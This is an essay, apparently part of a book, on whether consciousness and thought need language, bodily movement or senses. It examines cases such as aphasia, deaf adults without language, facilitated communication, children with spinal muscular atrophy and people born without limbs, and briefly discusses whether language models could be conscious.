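Ilyenkov's 1973 paper *On the Work of Meshcheryakov* describes a deaf-blind girl, Julia, who walked along a ravine and afterwards moulded its outline in plasticine. He thought her image of the ravine was the path of her own movements, condensed into a shape. He may well have been right about where the image came from, since she had no other way to discover a shape that large. But she was no longer walking along the ravine when she made the model, so she must have kept some record of its shape.

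## People without speech or language

Most of what we know about the inner lives of paralysed or deaf-blind people comes from what they have said, written or spelled. Other people cannot give such testimony because they cannot form words with their mouths, have lost their language through brain injury or illness, or never had a language. A person who only lacks speech may still think in words, but a person who has lost language may be unable to finish a sentence even in their head. Agency here means both moving the mouth or hands to communicate and the mental action of talking to oneself.

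### Children who understand speech but cannot produce it

In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described a boy with congenital anarthria, who had never been able to speak because he could not control the muscles used in speech. Yet he understood English. He could answer grammatically complicated questions and follow spoken instructions, even when the instructions came from a tape recorder, so he was not just taking hints from the speaker's face or hands.

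Around this time, Alvin Liberman and his colleagues were developing a motor theory of speech perception, which held that listeners recognize speech sounds by relating them to the movements that would produce them. Like the sensorimotor theory, it explains a kind of perception by practical knowledge of movement. Lenneberg's boy had no practice at producing words, so he could not have learned the commands for those movements by speaking and hearing the results. A defender of Liberman could say that the boy's brain still contained the right commands and his muscles could not carry them out.

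Stromswold and Lichtenstein, in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*, review Lenneberg's case and add a similar one. The child they studied had developmental apraxia, difficulty planning the movements of speech, and had essentially no speech but no trouble understanding it. They tested how well the child could identify phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words such as "bat" and "pat". They also tested 28 typically developing children to see how closely the ability to identify these sounds is related to the ability to say them, and concluded that both sets of results supported Lenneberg. Gernsbacher (2004), in *Language is More than Speech*, used medical records, home videos and a mother's journal to follow another child with severe speech difficulties from birth to age eight.

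Scott Smith kept thinking when curare left him unable to speak, but he had been talking for decades. Lenneberg's boy had never talked, so his understanding cannot have come from earlier speech. But he had a language, as did Bauby and the man with the brain implant, so we cannot learn from them what happens to consciousness without one.

### A monk who lost his words for hours at a time

Aphasia usually follows a stroke, and people whose loss of language is severe and permanent can never describe what it is like. *Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia* (Lecours and Joanette, 1980) reports the case of Brother John, who could describe it because his loss of language was temporary. He was a 50-year-old French-speaking monk who answered readers' letters for his order's magazine. His epileptic seizures disrupted his language but left him awake. Short spells lasted up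 to about five minutes, and long ones lasted between one and eleven hours and came twelve to fifteen times a year.

At the worst point of a long spell, Brother John could hardly speak and could not tell French from a foreign language. As he improved, he began to speak fluent nonsense, including an invented word that recurred in every spell. He did not know he was saying it and was surprised when the researchers told him afterwards. During the same phase he could recite long prayers almost perfectly. His fluent speech was therefore a poor guide to what he was thinking.

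His inner speech failed along with his outer speech. "I could not tell you more than I could tell myself," he said of one spell. He knew that someone ought to tell the janitor he was leaving the convent, but he had trouble finding the words even in his head.

He nevertheless acted sensibly. He kept a small radio within reach and switched it on to check whether he could understand speech yet. He recorded his nonsense speech on tape because Lecours and Joanette had asked him to, sometimes weeks earlier. Once, when he had to answer the telephone, he repeated "Allo!" louder and louder so that the caller would blame a bad line. He knew that something was badly wrong with his language, and sometimes wept because he felt so isolated.

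A severe spell once began as his train approached a small Swiss town he had never visited. He got off with his suitcases, showed his ticket and found a hotel, where he held out his medical bracelet. The attendant turned him away. At a second hotel he gave the receptionist his passport, open at the page she needed. Later, in the restaurant, he could not read the menu, so he pointed to a line that he thought was neither a starter nor a dessert. It was fish, which he disliked, so he ate the vegetables. He slept until his language came back, then went downstairs to explain himself to the receptionist.

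The story seems to rest on his own memory, but Lecours and Joanette had observed him in other spells over five years and seen similar behaviour. About three hours into one spell, while his speech and writing were still impaired, he solved eleven of twelve written arithmetic problems, including 13 × 21. The evidence is weaker for the peak of a spell, when his language was most disrupted, because they never gave him their routine tests of gesture and recognition then.

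Brother John could also draw on a lifetime of language. He knew what hotels, passports and menus were for, partly because people had told him. Lecours and Joanette doubted that he could have sat with his eyes closed during a spell and thought about a treatise by Thomas Aquinas. But he could still feel lonely, remember a promise and plan a deception when he had few or no words. His case is good evidence that consciousness and intention can continue without working language, but not that either could develop without it.

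### Arithmetic and reasoning in severe aphasia

Brother John's losses were temporary, but the language scientist Rosemary Varley and her colleagues have studied people with lasting aphasia. In 2005 they reported on three men with severe grammatical difficulties who could not reliably tell "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion", where only the order of the words shows who died. The men could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal had described a man with severe aphasia who could work out the causes of events and recognize that another person had a false belief.

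These men still had some words, and some people with aphasia also struggle with arithmetic. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* reports that some participants did well on most number tasks, but two with Broca's aphasia, in which speech is slow and halting, were severely impaired. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study that compared 14 people with a form of progressive aphasia to 28 healthy people. Of the number skills tested, the patients were worst at calculation, and their overall difficulty with numbers remained after the researchers adjusted for their language problems.

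An injury can damage language and arithmetic together even if neither depends on the other, so such cases do not undermine the evidence from Varley's. A person who reasons well with very little language is harder to explain if reasoning requires language. Some parts of arithmetic may depend on words more than others do. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* mentions a patient with Broca's aphasia who was very bad at recalling the answers to sums but excellent at working them out from other facts. Most of us learn our times tables by reciting them, so losing words could plausibly make them harder to recall.

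Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many findings like Varley's, including reports that some people with severe aphasia can reason logically, find their way around, judge what others believe and sort objects by meaning. They also cite brain scans of healthy people, which show that a network of areas in the left half of the brain becomes active when someone understands or produces sentences in speech, writing or sign. The network is largely inactive when the same person does arithmetic, solves logic problems or thinks about another person's beliefs. Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude that no form of thought anyone has tested requires language, though they allow that words can make some thinking easier.

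Jeffrey Watumull disagrees. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, he argues that language, like art, is not for anything. He thinks it creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. Brother John's spells are a problem for this view, because he could plan during them without being able to communicate with himself in words. Watumull could reply that he means abstract thinking, such as thinking about Aquinas, rather than finding a hotel. Lecours and Joanette's doubt leaves room for this reply. But their doubt is about abstract thought, and a man who dislikes his fish is conscious even if he can't think abstractly.

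Other critics say that language is spread widely through the brain, and Fedorenko and colleagues have published a reply. If the critics are right, people could be using language even when the usual language areas are inactive, and the scans would be weaker evidence than they seem. The evidence from aphasia would be largely unaffected, since it comes from what people can do rather than from brain activity.

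### People who grow up without a first language

Deaf children whose parents sign to them acquire language much as hearing children do. But many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some go for years with little or no language they can perceive. The nineteenth-century essay *What the Deaf and Dumb Are before Instruction* attributed the misfortune of deaf people to the fact that others communicate by sound.

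Fedorenko and colleagues say that being deprived of language harms many aspects of thinking, partly because people learn so much from what others tell them. Children who have gone without language can still learn mathematics, reason about how things are related, follow chains of cause and effect, and acquire rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

A few people reach adulthood without language. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010) suggests that they may be less rare than we think. It describes a profoundly deaf Mexican immigrant whose hearing parents could not teach him to sign. The interpreter Susan Schaller met him in a class in Los Angeles when he was 27, and called him Ildefonso in her book *A Man Without Words* (1991). When she signed to him, he copied her movements as if they were instructions. She eventually stopped addressing him and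 acted out lessons with an imaginary pupil in an empty chair, playing both parts. After days of this, he suddenly understood that the sign for a cat stood for cats. He began pointing at things around the room and demanding their signs, then wept.

Before he met Schaller, his teacher, Ildefonso had crossed a border, done farm work and learned to avoid immigration officers. Anyone who watched him do these things would have taken him to be conscious. He communicated by gestures with a deaf brother, so whether he had no language at all depends on how much structure those gestures had. Schaller is almost the only source for the story, and she did not test him formally. When she later asked him what life had been like before language, he was reluctant to talk about it and could tell her little.

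### Ballard's memories and Wittgenstein's doubt

The psychologist William James quoted the childhood memories of Melville Ballard, who taught at the college for deaf students in Washington, to show that thought is possible without language. Ballard had lost his hearing in infancy and, as a boy, communicated with his family by pantomime. He recalled that while riding with his father on business trips, two or three years before he began to learn written language, he asked himself how the world had come into being. Once, passing a tree stump, he wondered whether the first man had risen out of it. He dismissed the idea as absurd, because the stump was only what remained of a tree, and the tree must itself have grown from the ground.

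Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses Ballard in section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wonders what Ballard can have meant, and would like to ask him whether he is sure that his account is "the correct translation of [his] wordless thought into words". He also wonders why this question comes up here when it does not seem to exist otherwise. He calls the recollections "a queer memory phenomenon" and does not know what anyone can conclude from them about Ballard's past. He does not accuse Ballard of lying, and is unsure even whether to say that Ballard's memory deceives him.

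Someone can check a translation from German against the German sentence, but Ballard had no original sentence to check his translation against. Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein says that our criterion for someone's talking to himself is what he tells us and how he otherwise behaves. As a boy, Ballard could not put his question into words, and he describes no behavior that would distinguish a child wondering about the origin of the world from one vaguely puzzled by a stump. Wittgenstein's point is that it is unclear what would make Ballard's translation correct, not just that we lack evidence for it.

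Another reason for caution is that Ballard probably knew which memories would interest people. He worked in deaf education, and teachers of deaf children had long been curious about what their pupils believed before they came to school, especially about religion. Peet, the head of New York's school for the deaf, wrote about the subject in *Notions of the Deaf and Dumb before Instruction* (1855). Without meaning to mislead, Ballard might have given a childhood feeling a more philosophical form than it originally had.

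Wittgenstein does not deny that people can think without words. He imagines testing a blunt pen, making a face and writing on with a gesture of resignation, much as if he had thought, "Oh well, it'll do." By that standard, Brother John was thinking when he shouted into the telephone, and so was Keller when she pretended to turn the handle of an ice-cream freezer. His doubt is about elaborate thoughts that do not show in behaviour. Even if Ballard first asked his question about the world after those rides, it would be very strange to conclude that he felt no pleasure and saw no trees during them.

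### Dennett on language and human consciousness

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared human consciousness to a program that culture, and especially language, installs in the brain. He imagined an early human who asks for help aloud when nobody is there, hears his own question and finds he can answer it. Talking to himself has let one part of his brain use information held in another. With practice he can do this silently, and the habit gradually reorganizes his thinking. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett suggested that minds with and without language may differ so much that it is a mistake to call them both minds.

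Lenneberg's boy fits this theory, because he had acquired English and could presumably talk to himself in it. Aphasia is a problem for the theory only if the program needs a constant supply of words. Brother John's case counts against that version, because he still behaved like an adult human being when his inner speech broke down. But Dennett could say that forty-odd years of talking had already reorganized his brain. Testing whether language is needed to install the program requires looking at people who never had a language, such as Ildefonso before he met Schaller.

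Ildefonso's foresight and his dealings with other people make it unlikely that the difference is as great as Dennett suggested. But he had grown up among people who talked, used tools and handled money, so he had plenty of culture but little or no language. How his consciousness differed from other people's is also hard to find out, because he could describe it only after acquiring language, and by then, if Dennett is right, it had changed. Wittgenstein's question about translation would apply to anything he said about it.

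Dennett was mainly interested in what makes human consciousness distinctive. If he was right, language could be a cause of that distinctiveness, and self-talk perhaps part of it, without either being part of every experience. He would have objected to this description, because he rejected Block's idea that experience is separate from what it enables a creature to do. People who accept Block's distinction can agree that language transforms human thought and still say that Ildefonso tasted his food before he had a word for it.

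### Facilitated communication

It is easy to underestimate people who do not speak, but supporters of facilitated communication made the opposite mistake and credited them with sentences they had not written. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, who seems to type or point to letters. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States around 1990. Children with autism who had never spoken seemed to produce fluent sentences and even poems. If the sentences were their own, these children, like Lenneberg's boy, had a whole language but could not speak it.

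In Maine in 1992, a teenage girl seemed to accuse her family of sexual abuse in messages typed with a facilitator, Janyce Boynton. Howard Shane, a speech pathologist, was asked to find out who was writing. He showed the girl and Boynton pictures that the other could not see, because if both had seen the same picture, either could have produced the typed word. On one trial the girl saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, and they typed "cup". The answers kept matching what Boynton had seen. Boynton accepted the result, gave up the method and later became one of its critics.

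Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a larger test in 1993, with twelve people with autism and nine facilitators. Sometimes both members of a pair saw the same picture, sometimes they saw different ones, and sometimes the facilitator saw none. The pairs typed correct names only when the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, they often typed the name of the facilitator's picture.

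Some defenders replied that being tested made the disabled people anxious. Anxiety could explain a blank or wrong answer, but not an answer that correctly described a picture only the facilitator had seen. The facilitators were generally sincere. People can make small guiding movements without noticing, as they do when using a Ouija board. Bauby's helper could not have guided his eyelid in this way.

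The tests showed that the messages came from the facilitators. They did not show that the disabled people had no minds, or even that they had failed to recognize the pictures. The girl may have known what a key was without being able to spell the word. Other reasons to think she was conscious, such as how she responded to people and to things she liked or disliked, existed before anyone held her hand over a keyboard, and the tests did not weaken them.

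The same thing happened with Rom Houben, a Belgian man whom doctors had considered vegetative for more than twenty years after a car crash. The neurologist Steven Laureys examined him, scanned his brain and concluded that he was conscious. In 2009 newspapers around the world printed messages in which Houben, with a facilitator supporting his hand, seemed to describe his years of frustration. Laureys's team then presented a series of words and objects to Houben while the facilitator was out of the room. When she returned, the two of them could not type the right answers. The descriptions were not Houben's, but Laureys had not relied on them for his diagnosis.

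## People who could never move or use their limbs

Bauby and Scott Smith had moved normally for decades before their paralysis, so a defender of action-based theories can say that they were still using skills they had learned in that time. This reply works for almost any adult who becomes paralysed, but it fails if people who never could learn such skills can perceive and think as well as others do.

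People born without PIEZO2 have never had normal touch, but they have always been able to move. The most relevant cases here are people who have been unable to walk, use their hands or move their faces since birth or early childhood. In this section, agency means bodily movement, and embodiment means having limbs and muscles to move with. Nobody is known to have lacked all movement from the start, so in each case only some kinds of movement are missing. Healthy fetuses kick, and a child who had never moved even its eyes would have almost no way to show that it was conscious.

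### The kittens in the carousel

The best-known evidence that early movement matters comes from kittens. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day. During those hours, they put pairs of kittens in a lit apparatus like a small carousel. One kitten walked round in a harness, and its movements pulled the other round in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten in the harness changed its view by walking.

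The carried kittens could look around from the basket, and between sessions they could walk about in the dark. They had therefore practised both seeing and walking, but never at the same time. Prinz describes the experiment as if it involved just two kittens, and he overstates what the carried kittens had lost by describing one as unable to move.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop. The carried kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart and could not use sight to guide their paws. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop visually guided behaviour. Noë takes the experiment as support for his view that seeing itself involves an understanding of movement.

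Prinz replies that the carried kittens could see. After their release, they walked around and responded to objects, though clumsily, and they soon recovered. He thinks they had not yet learned which paw movement goes with which sight, or what an edge means for an animal on foot. He says the experiment does not rule out that both kittens in a pair had the same visual experiences.

A later experiment by Hein and his colleagues makes part of this explanation less convincing. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens avoided the cliff with only the first eye open, but failed with only the second open. They had plenty of experience of walking while able to see, so they should have known what a drop meant. Either they could apply this knowledge only to signals from one eye, or the other eye gave them a poorer sense of depth. In the second case, walking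 does affect how vision develops, but it could do so only as a cause, as food affects how bones develop.

Walking itself may not be the cause. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues tested whether carried kittens were simply paying less attention. Some of their kittens could not walk but watched toy cars race round a track, and others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow one, but kittens with the same amount of light and less to interest them did not. This suggests that walking helps partly by giving an animal a reason to look. It does not show that vision develops without any movement, because the kittens watching the cars could still move their heads.

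Held also found that adults wearing prisms adapted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. But other researchers found no difference between active and passive movement, and some reported adaptation without movement. By the late 1970s, the usual view was that moving oneself helps adaptation but is not essential for it.

### Toddlers who had never crawled

Babies who can crawl are better at some spatial tasks than babies of the same age who cannot. In a classic test, an adult hides a toy in one place several times, then hides it somewhere else while the baby watches. Young babies keep searching in the old place. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews studies in which babies who could crawl, or who had moved around in a baby-walker, made this mistake less often. The baby-walker result suggests that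 moving around itself helps, since those babies were not necessarily mature enough to crawl.

If children had to crawl or walk to understand space, those who never did would find spatial tasks very hard. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. In type 2, the intermediate form, weakness appears between six and eighteen months of age, and the children cannot crawl or walk.

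James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer published a study of twelve such children in 2002. The children averaged about two and a half years old and had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. An experimenter hid a small object under one of several cups on a tray, then turned the tray half a circle before letting the child search. The children did as well as healthy children of the same age. In a second study, fourteen children with the disease had to find an object an experimenter had moved out of sight, and they did better than the healthy group. In a third, twelve French-speaking children with the disease understood words for spatial relations as well as other children did, and used some of them better, especially the phrases for "in front of" and "behind".

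The children had lost only some of their movement, although Prinz takes this research to show that people whom disease prevents from moving in early life still understand space normally. Most children with type 2 can sit, and these children could reach for the cups. They could also look around, and had presumably kicked and grasped for months before the weakness set in. They resembled the kittens in the basket in that others moved them through a world they could see. The comparison is imperfect because nobody tested the children on a visual cliff or the kittens on finding hidden objects.

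Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière offer two explanations for the children's success. Children who cannot fetch a toy have a strong reason to learn to say exactly where it is, so that someone else will. They may also watch more carefully. In the second study, they were slower than healthy children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the next. Weak muscles would have slowed them on both trials, so they may have spent longer studying the problem on the first.

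A girl who gets her father to move a toy is still acting on the world and learning from the results, as a sensorimotor theorist could point out. But she is practising conversation, not the bodily skill that Noë says a perceiver must have.

These were small studies, and later findings are mixed. The systematic review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* calls the evidence on these children's thinking contradictory, and SMA News Today's *SMA may affect some cognitive abilities in type 2 and 3 children* reports research that found possible difficulties. The review also mentions children with type 1, a more severe form, who took a picture-matching test using an eye tracker. They could move far less than the children with type 2, but the test depended on their remaining eye movements.

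Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière warn that a child with a serious disease may develop the same ability in a different way, so these results may reveal little about how healthy children learn. This does not weaken the case against Noë, because if a child can come to understand space without crawling or walking, then neither is necessary for it.

### Recognizing actions without arms

When people watch someone else move, parts of the brain that control their own movements become active. Some neuroscientists concluded that we recognize an action by mentally imitating it, an idea much like Liberman's theory of speech perception. If they are right, people born without arms should have trouble telling what other people are doing with theirs, because they have never made the movements and their brains do not seem to contain the usual areas for controlling the missing limbs.

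Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people and partly changed their minds. Several of the eight had no arms. Others had a few fingers on a short limb, and one woman had normal, working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders. Seven could use their legs, though one of them had a leg that was shorter than usual. The eighth had no legs and only two rigid fingers.

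In the first task, the participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar. Each clip started very short and got longer until they could name the action. They needed no more of the clip than people with ordinary arms did.

In the next, harder task, the participants saw only twelve moving dots, which marked an actor's main joints. People with ordinary arms typically named 14 of 20 arm actions correctly, and 17 of 20 actions that mainly involved the legs. The seven participants who had legs typically named 10 arm actions and 18 leg actions. The person with neither arms nor legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, everyone recognized nearly all of them.

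Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that silent imitation is unnecessary for recognizing familiar actions in clear view but helps when the view is poor. Perhaps copying an unfamiliar pattern lets people hold it in mind while they work out what it is. Movement can therefore influence perception without being part of all perception. Even the participants who could not name an action presumably saw the dots moving.

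People born without arms may develop unusually good vision to compensate, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza cannot rule this out. But they point to a patient, J.R., whose brain disease gradually damaged the regions that control movement. He had increasing difficulty performing actions, yet for three years he recognized them as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. Adaptation from birth cannot explain his performance. His lifetime of movement might, but that explanation would not apply to people born without arms.

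Research on faces supports the same conclusion. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognize expressions as well as other people do, although they have never been able to smile or frown.

None of this evidence directly tests the sensorimotor theory of vision. The people without arms had never learned to use arms like the ones they were watching, but they could move their eyes and heads, and most could walk, so they had learned how the view changes with movement.

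### Feeling limbs that never existed

People born without limbs can have phantom limbs, as amputees do. In 2000 Peter Brugger and his colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who felt vivid phantoms of both and could "move" them. According to *How the Mind Creates the Body and What Can Go Wrong*, brain scans during these movements showed activity in the premotor and parietal cortex, which help plan actions, but not in the primary areas for movement and touch.

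Brugger's group also stimulated her motor cortex with magnetic pulses, and she felt her phantom hand move. According to *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, she never felt the twitches that people who have lost a hand feel in their phantoms, and she often felt hers move long after the pulse. The same article reports that in four people who were born without a limb and had no phantom, pulses made the stump muscles contract but produced no feeling of a missing hand.

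Longo, Long and Haggard say in *Mapping the Invisible Hand* (2012) that such cases show phantom limbs do not depend on remembering a former limb. The brain might contain a plan of the whole human body from birth, or people might build up the sense of a hand by seeing other people's hands. Either would explain how the woman could feel a hand move without ever having moved one.

A defender of action-based theories could argue from the activity in her premotor cortex that her feeling of movement consisted in planning it. The scans are compatible with that, but they leave no role for the hand or for any skill acquired by using it. She did have upper arms and had moved them all her life, so she knew in general what moving a limb was like.

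Such phantoms are unusual. None of Vannuscorps and Caramazza's eight participants had felt one. *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators* cites postal surveys in which between 8 and 18 per cent of people born without a limb reported phantom sensations, though people who had these sensations may have been more likely to reply. But even one genuine case is enough to show that a person can feel a limb they have never had.

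### Madeleine J.

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes a woman he calls Madeleine J., who came to his hospital at 60. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage. Her family had always done everything for her. She was witty and extremely well read, though Sacks had expected her to know little. She called her hands useless lumps of dough and could not use them even to read Braille, so other people had read books to her.

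Sacks found that she could feel a light touch or a pinprick on her hands and the movement of her fingers, but she could not recognize anything he put in her hands. He suspected that she had never learned to use them because nobody had let her try, so he asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach now and then. One day, hungry and impatient, she reached out and took a bagel. She was soon exploring objects and faces with her hands, and within a year she was known locally as a sculptor.

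This may lend some support to O'Regan and Noë's view, since she apparently learned to recognize objects by touch only when she began to handle them. But she had felt the pinprick before that, and had spent decades thinking about books without ever holding one.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat cited Madeleine's case in defense of Cyc, a project he led to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued for years that no such program could succeed, because human understanding depends on having a body and skills. Lenat replied that Madeleine could neither see nor use her hands and had still acquired common sense, largely from books.

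In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus answered that she was nothing like a computer. She was skilled at talking to people, had physical and emotional feelings, and had a body with an inside and an outside that could move around in the world. He argued that she could therefore partly share other people's way of living in it.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought both had missed the importance of language. He agreed with Dreyfus that our concepts would be different if human bodies were different. But Madeleine did not need a typical body, because she could learn those concepts by talking to people who had one. In his view, a person needs only enough of a body to learn the language. He later offered himself as an example. After years of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, he could answer technical questions so well that experts could not reliably tell his answers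 from a physicist's, although he had never done the work himself.

Dreyfus was right that Madeleine had much more of a body than Lenat acknowledged. She had known hunger all her life, and hunger finally made her reach for the bagel. But his reply is also a concession, because if feeling hungry and having an inside and an outside are enough for understanding, the skilled use of hands and eyes is not essential to it. Kyselo and Di Paolo made a similar concession about locked-in patients when they located embodiment in the living body.

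All three men were arguing about understanding, and none of them doubted that she was conscious.

### Why machines are a different question

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it. He cited Helen Keller's education to argue that there was no need to worry much about the machine's legs or eyes. But Keller had working legs, and Turing was writing about whether a machine could be educated, not whether it could feel anything.

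A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers considers one objection to the idea that such a program is conscious, which is that it has no senses and no body. He thinks a being without either could still have conscious thoughts, for instance about mathematics, although its experience would be much narrower than ours. He also noted that developers were already connecting these models to images, robots and virtual bodies, so the objection would apply to fewer systems over time.

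In the same year, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues listed features that would make an AI system a stronger candidate for consciousness, including agency and embodiment. In their sense, a system has agency if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs to pursue goals, especially if it can balance competing goals. It has embodiment if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model to perceive or to control what it does. Embodiment so defined is close to what O'Regan and Noë mean by sensorimotor knowledge. A program with a simulated body could have it, and a locked-in patient probably does.

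Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, finds it much harder to apply the word "consciousness" to a language model, because people learned to use the word among other creatures with bodies, in a world they shared. He recognizes that people have also always talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so the idea of a mind without a body is familiar. Another difference is that a language model produces text in small pieces, and someone could pause it for a year between two pieces without changing what comes next. A living brain cannot pause like that, even when the person is lying still. Shanahan does not decide whether such a system is conscious, and thinks the most we can do is describe its consciousness poetically. He discusses only chatbots of the kind available in early 2024, without the tools or ability to process images that many later systems have.

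Madeleine's case shows that a person can think and feel without having used her hands. This removes one reason for denying that a machine could be conscious, but it gives no reason to believe that any machine is.

A language model's reports of experience are also weaker evidence than Madeleine's. When she talked about a book, nobody had to wonder whether she was conscious, because she had a human brain and reacted to hunger and pain as other people do. A language model has learned from what people have written about their experiences, so it can produce similar sentences whether or not it has any experiences of its own. The tests of facilitated communication had to establish whose words were on the screen, and a model's descriptions of its feelings raise much the same question.

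Even if every conscious human turned out to need a living body, a machine might still become conscious in some other way, unless Seth is right that consciousness depends on life itself.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much depends on such assumptions. They distinguish five levels of organization on which consciousness might depend: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organization as a living organism, and its relationship with its environment. In their worked examples, the estimated probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on which levels they assume matter and how they read the evidence. They give these figures to illustrate the effect of the assumptions, not as real estimates. We cannot use cases like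 Madeleine's to determine which level is the right one, because in a patient the brain's computations and the living body are always present together.

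## Brains cut off from both senses and muscles

Everyone described so far kept some link with the world or with their own body. Scott Smith could hear under curare, Kim can see, and even the man with the brain implant heard the tone and tried to change it.

Their cases leave open the view that consciousness needs some exchange of signals between the brain and everything outside it. Testing that view means either extrapolating from people who have lost a great deal to someone who has lost everything, or finding a brain that has lost nearly everything. Embodiment here covers the senses, the muscles and the living body, and agency includes mental action, because the question is whether consciousness could survive losing all of them at once.

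### Dreams

Most people's brains are partly cut off from their senses and muscles every night. During REM sleep, the brain keeps sending commands to move, but nearly all the muscles are slack. *Sleep Paralysis and Lucid Dreaming* (Ableidinger and Holzinger, 2023) gives the usual explanation that this paralysis stops sleepers from acting out their dreams. Sometimes the paralysis continues after a person wakes, leaving them able to move little except their eyes. They often sense an intruder who is not there.

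The sleeping brain also blocks much of its sensory input. A woman asleep in a dark room can dream of a bright beach with no light for her eyes to explore. Noë could say that his theory does not apply to dreaming because dreaming is not perceiving. But dreaming is certainly experience, so it still bears on wider claims about consciousness.

Dreamers are still far from cut off. Some people know that they are dreaming and can signal this to researchers by moving their eyes left, right, left and right, as agreed beforehand. Researchers have also sent signals to sleepers to make them realize that they are dreaming. The brain keeps regulating the heart and lungs during dreams, so Thompson and Cosmelli can count dreaming among the activities of a living body.

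Dreams show that vivid experience needs little sensation and almost no movement, but they are poor examples of experience without agency. People often run, argue and search for things in their dreams, and their brains issue commands to move. A defender of action-based theories could therefore say that the experience of running consists in those commands.

### Sleepers who describe nothing

Some Indian and Tibetan traditions describe a kind of sleep in which a person is aware but has no thoughts, images or sensations. Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022), in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, looked for people who had experienced something like it. They surveyed 573 people online, interviewed 18 of them and analysed the reports of 12.

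All 12 people described a period of "nothingness". One said, "There's an awareness. But there's nothing to be aware of." For four, this period began when a dream dissolved, in one case after the dreamer jumped into the air. Five entered it while falling asleep, and the other three simply found themselves in it. Most didn't feel that they had a body, but they did feel that they were somewhere.

When questioned more closely, people reported being aware of quite a lot, including flashes, coloured shapes and a sound that one person felt but did not hear. Four were also trying to stay aware or to explore the state, and one had a fairly complicated thought during it, realizing that this was the sort of experience the interviewer wanted to hear about.

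The interviews took place some time after the experiences, and nobody had recorded the participants' brain activity, so it is not certain that they were asleep. Most participants already knew about this kind of experience, which some traditions treat as a high achievement in meditation. The three researchers who sorted the descriptions into categories agreed only moderately. A sleep laboratory could fix some of these problems by waking people and asking them at once, but these experiences are rare and hard to produce on demand.

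The reports suggest that experience can become very sparse and that a person can stop feeling their body altogether. But they don't show that the body contributed nothing, because signals from the body can reach the brain without being felt. Ian Waterman could detect brushing on his skin without feeling it, and a sleeper's brain receives many signals that the sleeper never notices.

### Ketamine and Guillain–Barré syndrome

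*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) collects cases of more complete isolation. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from outside and inside the body so thoroughly that surgeons can operate. The patient does not respond, but may later describe vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Doctors learn about these experiences only afterwards, so some might have happened as the drug wore off.

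Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, comes closer to cutting the brain off from both senses and muscles. In the worst cases, patients cannot move at all, not even their eyes or face, and lose most sensation. They can also lose the reflexes of the head, which makes them seem brain-dead. But their brains look normal on a scan and can show the electrical activity of someone awake. Many who recover are confused and remember little, though some recall being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

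Bayne and colleagues also cite a patient who was conscious even though several conditions together had temporarily cut off sight, hearing, touch and all movement. If consciousness depended on a steady exchange with the outside world, these patients should have lost it. But some signals from inside the body probably reached the brain, and their blood still carried hormones, sugar and carbon dioxide there. They had also had a lifetime of ordinary experience beforehand, and nobody knows whether they had stopped trying to move.

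### A disconnected hemisphere

Bayne and colleagues use the phrase "island of awareness" for a stream of experience that no signal from the world or the body can shape and no movement can express. They think one might exist inside the heads of some children who have had surgery for severe epilepsy.

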